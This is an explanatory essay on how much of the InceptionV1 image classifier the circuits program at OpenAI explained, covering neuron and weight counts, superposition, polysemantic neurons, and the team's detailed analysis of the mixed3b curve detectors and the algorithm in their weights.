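# How much of an image classifier the circuits program actually explained

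## InceptionV1 and the attempt to understand it neuron by neuron

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers at Google and two American universities built it in 2014 and won that year's ImageNet classification contest with it. Between 2018 and 2021, a team at OpenAI led by Chris Olah tried to reverse engineer the trained network, an effort known as the circuits program. They tried to work out what its individual neurons respond to, and then to read the learned numbers that connect them, roughly as one reads computer code. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) treats this effort as the original project of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover understandable mechanisms from trained networks.

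InceptionV1 is tiny and old by the standards of 2026. It still matters because Olah, in his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, challenged the field to fully understand one neural network. He wrote that no human being understood any non-trivial network at the time, and he thought that doing so even once, with immense effort, would profoundly change how people talk about neural networks. InceptionV1 was his obvious candidate because his team had already put so much work into it.

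### From pixels to a category

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe the design in *Going deeper with convolutions*. The input is a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, represented by 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. The output is 1,000 numbers, one per category, which a final step turns into probabilities. The network has 22 layers with adjustable weights, and summing over the layers gives about 6.8 million weights. Training meant running some 1.2 million photographs through the network, each with one correct category, and slightly adjusting the weights so that the correct category scored higher.

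The only signal in that procedure was the category name, with no mention of curves, wheels or snouts. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found it surprising that curve-detecting neurons emerged anyway.

A complete explanation of InceptionV1 would also have to cover its mistakes. A single copy of the network, given one crop of each image, left the correct category out of its top five guesses 10.07% of the time. The better-known contest figure of 6.67% comes from averaging seven networks over 144 crops per image.

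### How a neuron computes its activation

A single neuron does very little. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes on the total if the total is positive. Otherwise it passes on zero. That last rule is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

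Suppose a neuron has three inputs, which come from a window detector, a wheel detector and a fur detector. Its weights are 0.5, 0.8 and −1.0, and its bias is −0.4. Over a car with a dog at the window, the inputs might be 2, 3 and 1. The total is 1.0 + 2.4 − 1.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so the neuron outputs 2.0. Over a patch of spaniel, the inputs might be 0, 0.5 and 2. The total is 0 + 0.4 − 2.0 − 0.4 = −2.0, so the neuron outputs zero. Positive weights excite the neuron and negative weights inhibit it, so the weights show that this is a crude car detector, but only to someone who knows what the three inputs detect.

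Position complicates the real neurons. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so a neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the layer below, say five positions by five, and applies the same weights wherever that patch sits on the image. One neuron is really one detector that runs in many places. In the layer called mixed3b, the grid has 28 by 28 positions, so each neuron produces 784 activations per image. Because a neuron's inputs come from a patch, the connection between two neurons is usually a small grid of weights rather than a single number, and one can look at the grid's shape. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the program's opening essay, describes a real car detector in the middle of the network. Window detectors excite it from the top of its grid, and wheel detectors excite it from the bottom.

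The layers run from conv2d0, next to the pixels, through mixed3a and mixed3b to mixed5b, just before the output. The first five, which the team calls early vision, contain 1,056 neurons. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) roughly describes what the rest represent: textures and simple patterns early on, things such as eyes, leaves and water in the middle, and abstractions that correspond to the output categories near the end.

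Starting with mixed3a, nine successive blocks each pass their input through four parallel branches with windows of different sizes, then concatenate the outputs for the next block. Large windows need many weights, so the branches with 3×3 and 5×5 windows first reduce the input with a bottleneck, a layer with few neurons and a 1×1 window. In mixed3b, the bottleneck before the 5×5 step reduces 256 inputs to 32. The 96 neurons of that branch then need about 85,000 weights, including the bottleneck's, instead of the roughly 614,000 that a direct connection would need.

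Bottlenecks save computation but are hard to interpret. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains that so much information passes through so few neurons that they often respond to several unrelated things. The paper skips the bottleneck by multiplying its weights with those of the next layer, which gives "expanded weights" between the two wider layers on either side. This ignores the ReLU in the middle, so the weights in many of the program's diagrams only approximate what the network computes. The approximation is usually helpful, but the paper shows a case where an excitation and an inhibition cancel out and a strong influence disappears from the diagram.

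Neurons of the same type also tend to end up in the same branch, though nobody designed the network to do this. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, counted 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, all in the 5×5 branch, which holds a fifth of the layer's neurons. They estimated the odds of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. Specialization in the later layers is less well understood. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, gave examples of it but still described it as an enigma.

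### Features, circuits and a neuron for cats and cars

In the circuits program, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a wheel or a floppy ear. Often a single neuron represents one. To find out which feature a neuron represents, the team relied heavily on two kinds of picture. Dataset examples are real photographs, grouped by how strongly they activate the neuron. Feature visualizations are synthetic images, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, make by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation.

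Photographs of dogs contain snouts, fur, collars and lawns together, so they can't show which of these the neuron responds to. Everything in a synthetic image, by contrast, is there because it raised the activation. But without extra constraints, the method produces a noisy pattern that activates the neuron and means nothing to a person, so researchers have to steer it toward more natural images. It also generally yields one extreme example, which may show only one of several things the neuron responds to.

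A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. One example detects dogs, which make up about a hundred of ImageNet's classes. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways over several layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and at the end both excite neurons that respond to a dog head facing either way. The team was somewhat surprised that training had produced this tidier solution, since the network could have responded to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

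Neuron 55 of layer mixed4e, usually written 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, rather than a subtle property that all three share. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for anyone trying to interpret circuits, because the weight between two neurons makes sense only if each neuron has a meaning. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

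The team attributes this to superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Their evidence was that layer mixed4c contains a clean car detector, but in the next layer the car signal goes to a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before mixing them. Mixing them does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, since a later layer can still recover which of the two was present, and it frees neurons for other uses.

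If each feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, a layer of n neurons has room for only n features at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that the networks do use these extra directions, provided the features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

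Two neurons can represent five features without confusion when only one feature is present at a time. The features' directions can be spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighboring direction, and −0.81 along the two far directions. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves 0.69 for the feature that is present and zero for the other four.

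When two features that are not neighbors occur together, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, which the subtraction reduces to zero. The absent feature between them reads 0.31. The output therefore shows a feature that is absent and neither of the two that are present, which is why sparsity matters so much.

InceptionV1 clearly contains polysemantic neurons, but superposition is still a hypothesis about where they come from. It has a proof of concept in toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much carries over to real ones.

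### The three claims

Olah and colleagues organized the program around three claims, which they labeled speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions (linear combinations of the neurons in a layer), and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
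3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The authors call this universality.

Zoom In modeled its list on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. It argued that stating a strong version of a view is useful even if parts of it might also be wrong.

*Zoom In* supports its three claims unevenly. The evidence for features is thousands of hours spent looking at neurons, which led the researchers to believe that the typical neuron (or, in some cases, some other direction in activation space) is understandable. The evidence for circuits is a handful of worked examples. The paper describes its evidence for universality as anecdotal. The researchers had seen curve detectors and a few other low-level features in several networks, but had not yet made a careful comparison.

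The claim about features is about directions, and a neuron is only one kind of direction, so a neuron like 4e:55 doesn't refute it. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any neuron that is hard to describe can be called a mixture of features that nobody has separated yet. The program also has no firm definition of a feature. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that he had no compelling one. He didn't want to define features by what humans can understand, since a network might have concepts that humans lack. He had in mind something like a fundamental unit of the network's computation.

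### What reverse engineering would take

Olah compared the task to reading a program whose variables have lost their definitions. There is a variable for "line", another for "dog", another for "wheel", and the question is how the program computes each from the ones before it. The weights hold the answer. But a weight says nothing until one knows which two things it connects, so he split the job into two steps:

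1. Correctly understand all the neurons.
2. Understand the weights connecting them.

The neurons have to be described correctly first, because a wrong description of one neuron leads to a wrong interpretation of every weight connected to it. The first layer is an exception. Its inputs are pixel colors, so one can display its weights as small pictures and see what they do. Olah also raised the question of how to formalize full understanding in his slides, but didn't answer it.

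In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights. Gabriel Goh extended the approach, and Nick Cammarata then applied it to larger and deeper circuits and studied curve detectors in detail. Ludwig Schubert analyzed a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. Michael Petrov, Shan Carter and later Chelsea Voss also contributed. The group was called the Clarity team.

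They published in Distill, an online journal known for interactive articles, using an experimental format called a thread. The thread combined short pieces on single circuits or small families of neurons with comments from experts in neighboring fields and an open chat channel. *Zoom In* opened it on March 10, 2020. By the time Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) published *Curve Circuits* the following January, the channel had more than 600 members, and the thread reached nine articles that spring. Distill intended threads for work at an earlier stage than its full papers, and told readers to treat this one as exploratory research.

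### Three questions in one

The question of how much of InceptionV1 the circuits program explained combines three separate questions, and the program could do well on one but poorly on another.

According to Olah's 2020 slides, about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons had a description. But the share of the network that has been described depends on what counts as a part. Neurons are easy to count, and so are the millions of weights. If superposition is right, however, the parts that matter are features, and nobody knows how many of those there are, so we can't calculate the percentage that have been described.

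A tally of described neurons doesn't measure how well each description holds. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described 4e:55 as responding to cats, foxes and cars. The 2020 description omitted foxes and added cat legs. Neither description is a serious error, but neither gives a way to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on a new photograph, and a tally would count the neuron as described in both years. The effort behind the descriptions also varied enormously. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), Olah and colleagues mention that some neurons were getting entire articles, while many others had received only a few minutes of investigation.

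It remains unclear how much the descriptions explain about which category the network assigns to a photograph. Someone could label every neuron accurately and still not know why the network classified a certain picture as a Siberian husky and not an Eskimo dog, because the result depends on how a great many contributions add up. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues generally examined the largest weights and left the many small ones alone. They didn't know how much the small weights mattered, but suspected it could be a lot. On the other hand, a few well-understood neurons might account for most of some decision, in which case a low count of understood neurons would understate what the team had achieved.

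Olah and colleagues acknowledged that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about a whole model's behavior. They expected that, with enough effort, one could build the second kind out of the first, but in 2020 this was still a hope. Olah later said that, for the sake of safety, he most wanted interpretability to provide a way to show that a model will never deliberately do some particular thing, in any situation. That is a statement about behavior, and labeling neurons, however many, cannot establish it without a way to get from circuits to behavior.

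## How many neurons and weights the researchers said they understood

In a single line of his 2020 slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. He didn't define "quite well" or "coverage". By then the researchers had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, perhaps about an hour for each one they felt they understood, which is a good reason to take the estimate seriously. But the percentage of neurons understood depends heavily on what counts as a neuron, and it doesn't show what percentage of the weights they understood.

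An example in the slides illustrates the standard for understanding a neuron. Neuron 4b:409 fires for photographs of dog heads. It could be a dog head detector, a snout detector that takes in a large area, or a detector for a fur texture that only heads have. Feature visualization produced a snout, eyes and fur in one overall structure, so Olah concluded that the neuron detects something more like a dog head. This is a sensible way to choose among the three guesses, but it shows only what activates the neuron most strongly.

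### The catalog of early vision

The estimate is easiest to examine in the first five layers, because the team published a catalog of all 1,056 neurons there and released the list for each layer as a data file. The catalog grew out of Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1.

The researchers sorted the neurons into families by hand. For each neuron, they looked at its feature visualization, its dataset examples, the neurons that feed it in the previous layer and those that use it in the next. They compared some of their labels with those of Net Dissect, an automated tool that labels a neuron with the concept it correlates with best. In mixed3b, Net Dissect weakly matched many neurons that looked to the team like ordinary curve or boundary detectors with other things, often objects that such an early layer probably can't detect. It matched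 neuron 372 with cats, but the team thinks the neuron detects whiskers pointing left. The team's label is more specific and probably better, but it depends on the researchers' judgment.

The families fit some layers better than others. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the catalog, 85% of the 64 neurons in conv2d0 belong to two families, which detect lines and contrasting colors. In conv2d2, line detectors make up about a quarter of the neurons (48 of 192), and the rest include tiny curves, corners and several kinds of texture.

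Mixed3b is the largest of the five layers, with 480 neurons, and the hardest to understand. Many of its neurons respond to features that are too complicated to describe as a simple shape or texture but not yet specific to any object. Some seem to be early forms of detectors for animal body parts, but they still respond to many other things.

The researchers could place a neuron in the catalog without understanding it. They suspected that some families were "real", while others were categories of convenience or ones in which they had little confidence. They defended sorting neurons this way by pointing out that Mendeleev sorted the elements, and biologists sorted species, before anyone had a theory to explain the groups. That's a fair defense of making a catalog, but nobody can check the 80% by counting the neurons that have a family, since the researchers could assign a neuron to one after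 only a few minutes of study.

### Three thousand out of how many?

If early vision means those 1,056 neurons, 80% of it is about 845 neurons. The other 2,155 or so that the team understood must then be in the later layers. With 10,000 neurons in total, the later layers have 8,944, and the team understood 24% of them.

The total is questionable. Distill's introduction to the thread also gives "around 10,000 unique neurons", counting each detector once however many positions it runs at, but the output channels in Szegedy and colleagues' architecture table add up to only 5,808. The three opening layers have 64, 64 and 192, and the nine blocks after them have 256, 480, 512, 512, 512, 528, 832, 832 and 1,024.

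Reaching roughly 10,000 requires counting more parts of the network. The bottlenecks inside the nine blocks have 1,472 neurons, and the final layer has 1,000 outputs, one per category. During training, the network also had two auxiliary classifiers, small extra branches attached to its middle layers to strengthen the learning signal, each with another 1,000 category outputs. These bring the total to 10,280. This is a guess at what Olah and Distill counted, and they may simply have rounded generously.

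| What counts as a neuron | Total | 3,000 as a share of the total | 2,155 as a share of those outside the 1,056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output channels of the layers | 5,808 | 52% | 45% |
| The same, plus bottleneck neurons | 7,280 | 41% | 35% |
| The same, plus category outputs | 8,280 | 36% | 30% |
| The same, plus auxiliary category outputs | 10,280 | 29% | 23% |
| Olah's round figure | 10,000 | 30% | 24% |

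The top row probably gives the fairest estimate. The team's figure of 1,056 neurons for early vision leaves out the 272 bottleneck neurons in mixed3a and mixed3b, and counting the whole network the same way gives 5,808. By that count, the team understood about half of InceptionV1's neurons, well above the 30% that its own figures suggest.

The understood share could be lower. If the 10,000 includes category outputs, the 3,000 might include them too, since the meaning of an output such as "Siberian husky" is known without investigation. Subtracting 1,000 outputs from the 3,000 would leave 2,000 understood neurons among the 5,808, or 34%. This seems unlikely, because Olah presented the 3,000 as the result of systematically analyzing neurons with a range of techniques, but the slides don't rule it out.

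Rounding matters less than the choice of total. If "about 3,000" means 2,500 to 3,500 and "about 80%" means 75% to 85%, the team would have understood between 18% and 30% of the later neurons with a total of 10,000, and between 34% and 57% with a total of 5,808.

The 80% figure is for early vision, whose share of the network depends on whether you count neurons, weights or activations. Early vision has 18% of the 5,808 neurons and just under 10% of the weights, but it produces 77% of the roughly 2.8 million activations that those neurons compute for each image, because the early layers run their detectors over much finer grids. None of these percentages measures how much early vision matters to the final classification.

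### The neurons outside the count

Researchers must have at least looked at most of the neurons that Olah left out of his 3,000. The *Feature Visualization — Appendix* has pictures of every unit in layers 3a to 5b, or 5,488 neurons based on the layers' output widths, and the early vision catalog covers the other 320. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah said that his team had looked at every neuron in some vision models. The bottleneck neurons are the most likely exception, since the team usually multiplied together the weights going into and out of them instead of interpreting the neurons themselves.

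So the gap mostly consists of neurons that somebody looked at without finding a good explanation. The 3,000 excludes both neurons that remained unexplained after weeks of work and neurons that somebody only glanced at, and Olah didn't say how many there were of each. With more time, the team might have explained many of the neurons that got only a glance.

Some neurons probably have no good explanation of the kind the team was looking for. *Curve Detectors* says that not every neuron is meaningful, and polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars, are the obvious candidates. Olah's slides list as open questions how common these neurons are and whether anyone could detect them without a person inspecting each neuron. He also asked whether there were "hidden features" that researchers never see because each is always a small part of many neurons.

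The problem looks worst in the middle of the network. Bozoukov considers superposition prevalent in layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which have 2,896 of the 5,808 neurons, about half. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent features that people can interpret. In such cases the individual neuron was the wrong unit to explain, and more time spent on it might not have helped.

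It is unclear whether a polysemantic neuron should count as understood. The team could list the things that excite 4e:55, so in one sense it understood that neuron quite well. But the team wanted to understand neurons in order to make the weights readable, and the list doesn't do that for 4e:55. If the 3,000 includes many neurons like it, the number overstates how far the team had got with the first step of its plan.

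The team also described only the main function of most of the neurons it did understand. The researchers used feature visualizations somewhat like variable names in a program, and said that such a picture doesn't capture everything a neuron does. Even for the curve detectors, where they had seven kinds of evidence, Olah and colleagues couldn't rule out that something other than a curve makes the neuron fire in rare cases. They had much less evidence for most of the 3,000. "Quite well" probably meant that the team was confident about the main thing each neuron responds to. That is a real achievement for 3,000 neurons, but much less than knowing what each one does on every image.

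### Counting weights

The closest thing to a count of understood weights comes from the same 2021 interview, in which Olah told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit his team had really carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. This is the curve circuit, which builds curve detectors out of simpler line and edge detectors. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, gave the same figure in his Alignment Newsletter that year, and thought that understanding 50,000 parameters well enough to rewrite them from scratch was good evidence for the method.

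Wolfram's *Inception V1 Trained on ImageNet Competition Data*, a downloadable copy of the network, has exactly 6,998,552 parameters. One can reproduce that number from the architecture table. Multiplying the layers' widths by the sizes of their windows gives 6,990,272 weights, and the remaining 8,280 parameters are biases, one for each neuron if one includes the bottlenecks and the category outputs. (Adding up the table's own column of parameter counts seems to give only 6.8 million, because its "K" stands for 1,024. The final layer has 1,024 times 1,000 weights, and the table lists it as 1000K.)

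The curve circuit has about 0.7% of the network's weights, if both counts are of the same kind of weight. They may not be, because the weights in the team's diagrams are usually expanded weights, which skip the bottlenecks and far outnumber the weights in the actual network.

A curve detector in mixed3b, for example, takes its input from 32 bottleneck neurons over a grid of 25 positions, which makes 800 weights. Multiplying out the bottleneck connects the detector directly to all 256 neurons of mixed3a over the same grid, which makes 6,400 weights. The ten curve detectors together would have 64,000 expanded weights from that layer alone. If the curve circuit's 50,000 weights are expanded weights, then the circuit must leave out some of the detectors' inputs. It should also be compared with the whole network with every bottleneck multiplied out, which has about 25.3 million weights. The curve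 circuit would be 0.2% of that.

Both percentages underestimate how many weights the team understood, since it also studied circuits for dog heads, cars and boundaries between sharp and blurry areas. Nobody seems to have added up the weights in all these circuits. But the neuron count sets a rough upper limit on the total, because understanding a weight requires understanding the neurons at both of its ends.

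If the team understood 80% of the neurons in each early layer, it could at best read 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the weights between two such layers. In the later layers, which have 90% of the weights, the same calculation gives 20% if the team understood 45% of the neurons, and 6% if it understood 24%. The share is higher for the final layer, because the category outputs need no interpretation. For the whole network, the limit is between 10% and 30%. This is only a rough limit, because the calculation assumes that the understood neurons were spread evenly over the later layers, which they surely weren't.

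The team certainly read far fewer weights than that. For each early neuron, the team's online diagrams show the 50 strongest connections from the previous layer. A neuron in mixed3b has 256 possible inputs from mixed3a, so its diagram omits 206. Together, those 206 could still matter. If the 50 strong connections each contributed 0.2 to the neuron's total and the 206 weak ones each contributed 0.03, the weak ones would supply 6.2 out of 16.2, or 38%. The real contributions have different signs and may largely cancel out, but confirming that would require measuring them. *Visualizing Weights* suggests that polysemantic neurons are a reason to expect something important among the small weights, because a feature spread over many neurons could act through many weak connections.

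Counting weights arguably makes the task look harder than it is. The curve circuit consists largely of rotated copies of the same few patterns, so a person who understands one copy can understand the others with little extra work. Olah estimated that this reduces the work by a factor of 50, from 50,000 weights to about 1,000 that someone has to understand separately. He found this encouraging because a few reductions of that size would make much larger networks manageable.

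Symmetry does reduce the work of understanding the network, but it doesn't raise the share that the team explained, and may even lower it. Curves come at every angle, while the dog head circuit has only two mirrored pathways, so symmetry there can cut the work by about half at best. If most of InceptionV1 is more like the dog heads, then the curve circuit accounts for less than 0.7% of what there is to learn about the network. Nobody knows how much symmetry the later layers have, so it's hard to say how much less.

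### What full understanding would require

Olah's challenge to fully understand a single network looks very ambitious, because even by the most generous count, about half of the neurons and most of the weights remain unexplained.

His slides didn't define full understanding, but a claim he made to 80,000 Hours a year later could serve as a definition. He said that researchers could start with a network whose weights were all zero, write in the weights of one part by hand, and get something that does the same job as the original part. They could even splice the handwritten part into the original network. He called this a very high standard for understanding, and it is, because a vague description isn't enough to set a weight by hand.

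To meet this standard for all of InceptionV1, people would have to set about seven million weights using rules they can state, and the resulting network would have to classify photographs as the original does, including its mistakes. By 2020 the team had used a small Python program to set the weights this way for hundreds of neurons across five layers. *Curve Circuits* reports that the handwritten curve detectors approximate the learned ones across a range of angles and sizes. Shah pointed out that the handwritten detectors were less robust to colors and textures, so even this part of the network falls somewhat short of the standard.

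This probably explains why Olah described his team's progress so modestly even though he wrote that it understood 3,000 neurons quite well. *Zoom In* says that the team had only scratched the surface of a single vision model. In the interview, he said that one can understand part of a network more or less fully, but that this part is only a small fraction of the whole. Those remarks fit the weights much better than the neurons, half of which had been explained.

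Olah didn't think the remaining work was out of reach. Distill described 10,000 neurons as few enough for a group effort, and Olah said having 1,000 people systematically audit a network didn't seem entirely crazy if the stakes were high. Nothing on that scale happened for InceptionV1. By the time of the interview, Olah had left OpenAI and was working at Anthropic, a new company focused on large models.

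## The curve detectors, the most closely studied neurons

A family of ten neurons in mixed3b came closer to Olah's standard than any other part of InceptionV1. Each detects curves at a different angle. The team ran seven kinds of test on them, traced how the network computes them from pixels, and wrote replacements by hand. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda lists the curve detector circuit among the field's well understood ones.

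One reason the team chose curves was that it hoped to persuade skeptics that at least curve detectors exist, or else to find out exactly where they disagreed. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons respond to meaningful things at all, and some dismissed the whole subject; Olah recalled in his later talk that a colleague of many years once told him, matter-of-factly, that all interpretability research was bullshit. Nearly everyone accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, but many doubted that later layers contain detectors for ears or faces. Curve detectors fall between these two cases. Curves are also easy to draw with a computer, and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels.

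Each of the ten neurons responds most strongly to an arc with a radius of around 60 pixels, about a quarter of the width of the image. The response gradually weakens as the arc rotates away from the neuron's preferred angle.

Saying that a neuron "detects curves" can mean that curves themselves cause it to fire, rather than something that often accompanies them, that it fires for curves of many sizes, colors and textures, or that nothing else makes it fire. The team defended all three claims, and also claimed that the ten neurons together cover every angle. The claim that nothing else makes a neuron fire is by far the hardest to support, because it is about every possible image.

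In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the neurons are curve detectors. Four of them (feature visualization, dataset examples, synthetic curves and joint tuning) need only the neurons' activations. The other three use the weights to examine how the network builds the detectors, how later neurons use them, and whether a person can rebuild them. None of the seven is specific to curves, so researchers can also use them to test what other neurons do.

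### What makes a curve detector fire

Feature visualization produces a curve every time for these neurons. The team also tried adding a term that rewards variety among the images, which should reveal the other things a polysemantic neuron responds to, and still got only curves. This is good evidence that curves cause the firing, but it covers only the strongest responses. A neuron could also fire weakly for something unrelated, and feature visualization might never show it.

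So the researchers turned to real photographs. They concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379, because some of the work was slow and manual. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, so its output is usually zero. It fires at about 11% of its positions, or roughly 86 of 784 in an average photograph.

The content of the photographs changes steadily with the neuron's activation. The strongest activations come from curves that resemble the feature visualization, and weak ones come from curves that are too flat, slightly misaligned or otherwise defective. Values near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred angle, so such a curve inhibits the neuron more than no curve at all.

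Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly are of clocks, so it might detect clocks. To find out which part of a photograph was responsible, the team multiplied the activation of each mixed3a neuron by its weight into 3b:379. If we ignore the ReLU in the bottleneck, the total input to 3b:379 is the sum of these products plus the bias, so each product is one neuron's contribution to the total. The team then made a feature visualization of the contributing mixed3a neurons, which showed curves in the same places as the curves in the photographs.

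### Eight hundred hand-labeled images

Nick Cammarata labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the curve detector 3b:379. He sorted them into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves at an opposing angle. The sample had a fixed number of images from each activation range, so that rare strong activations were as well represented as common weak ones. The labels matched the activations well.

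Even so, 3b:379 fired on many images in which Cammarata hadn't seen a curve. The team visualized which mixed3a neurons were responsible and found subtle curves in many of these images. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because he had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. The team concluded that 3b:379 seems to be a superhuman curve detector in these cases.

That may be true, but the evidence is somewhat circular. The visualization is built from whatever excites the mixed3a neurons that feed 3b:379. The main ones detect lines and smaller curves, so the visualization will tend to contain curves even if the photograph doesn't. Asking a second, rested person to label the doubtful images would have been a better check.

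Another difficulty is that strong activations are very rare. If we weight the labeled images by how often each activation level occurs in ImageNet, most of the images labeled as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. This seems to count against the claim that the neuron detects curves, but a low rate of labeling errors could produce the same result. Suppose 100 of 100,000 image patches activate the neuron strongly, and only those 100 contain curves. If a person wrongly labels 1% of the other 99,900 as curves, that adds 999 false curves, and the neuron will appear to miss 91% of curves.

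The researchers attributed the result at least partly to labeling errors and the rarity of curves. For the same reasons, they didn't publish a precision-recall curve, which would have shown how often the neuron is responding to a curve when it fires, and what share of curves make it fire. Leaving it out was probably the right decision, but it leaves open how many curves the neuron misses.

"Curve Detectors" used a different measure, contribution to expected value, which multiplies each level of activation by how often it occurs. Suppose a neuron is run on 1,000 image patches and outputs 0 on 890 of them, 1 on 100 and 20 on the remaining 10. Its total output is 100 + 200 = 300, and the 10 strong patches supply 67% of it. If 9 of the 10 strong patches and 10 of the 100 weak ones contain curves, then patches with curves make up 19 of the 110 firings (17%) but supply 9 × 20 + 10 = 190 of the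 300 units of output (63%).

For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together supply 55% of the expected value. The team considered this conservative and attributed the other 45% to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Some of it could also come from a real secondary function too weak or too varied to notice, and the labels aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart. Labeling errors probably explain a good part of it, given the trouble with afterimages. But even if half of the 45% came from curves that Cammarata overlooked, more than a fifth of the neuron's output would still come from something else.

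How much this matters depends on what later layers do with weak activations. Right after mixed3b, a max-pooling step keeps only the highest activation in each small neighborhood of the grid. This discards the weak responses around a strong response to a curve, so the 55% may understate how much of the neuron's influence comes from curves. Where there is no curve nearby, the weak responses still reach later layers.

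### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

ImageNet photographs don't come with measurements of the curves in them, so the team wrote a program to draw curves with any angle and radius. Some of these drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The drawings that activated the neuron most had about the same angle and curvature as its feature visualization. Color, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference.

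The drawings also confirmed a less obvious prediction. A tight arc turns through more directions than a shallow one, and a full circle turns through all of them. So a neuron that detects curves facing a certain way should respond to a tight arc over a wider range of rotations. When the team plotted activation against angle and curvature, the strong responses formed a triangle that widened as curvature increased.

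To test whether the neuron responds to anything that bends in roughly the right direction, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when one of the lines matched the tangent of its preferred curve, and it responded most when the whole angle came closest to that curve. When the team rounded off the corner step by step, the response grew each time, which is convincing evidence that roundness matters. The neuron also responds partially to straight edges within a narrow range of angles, which the team interpreted as curves of infinite radius. That's geometrically reasonable, but most people wouldn't call a straight edge a curve, and photographs are full of straight edges.

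To measure joint tuning, the researchers rotated photographs that activate one curve detector and recorded the responses of all ten neurons in the family. As one neuron's response faded, the next one's grew, and each neuron's responses formed a bell shape centered on a different angle. The ten neurons therefore seem to be rotated versions of one detector.

The ten curve detectors cover every angle only roughly. If they were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, but the family has two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons, which the team calls double curve detectors because they respond to curves at two angles, help fill the gaps. Researchers who later reanalyzed the layer with learned features found additional curve detectors there.

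### The algorithm in the weights

All the tests so far could have come out the same way if the network computed curves by a method nobody understood. Reading the weights is meant to rule this out. The Alignment Newsletter quotes the team's short description of the algorithm, which begins with Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to an edge at one angle. The network combines these into rough line detectors, or proto-lines. It combines proto-lines into cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors, then combines both into the ten curve detectors in mixed3b.

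At each stage, the detector for a simpler shape excites the detector for a more complex one wherever the simpler shape matches the more complex shape's tangent. For example, an arc like the top of a circle rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right. A neuron can detect this arc if it has positive weights from a rising-line detector on the left side of its grid, a level-line detector in the middle and a falling-line detector on the right.

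Early curve detectors excite the later ones in much the same way. Olah and colleagues show the five-by-five grid of weights between an early and a late detector with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, with small negative or zero weights around them. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the arc where the orientations match better.

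The negative weights could also explain why the ten curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, the team's name for weak firing in response to a curve turned by 180 degrees. Early curve detectors in mixed3a do have them. Suppose one early detector outputs 1 for an upward curve and 0.3 for a downward one, and its opposite does the reverse. A later neuron that weights the first by +1 and the second by −1 gets a total of 0.7 from an upward curve and −0.7 from a downward one. The ReLU turns the negative total into zero, which removes the echo.

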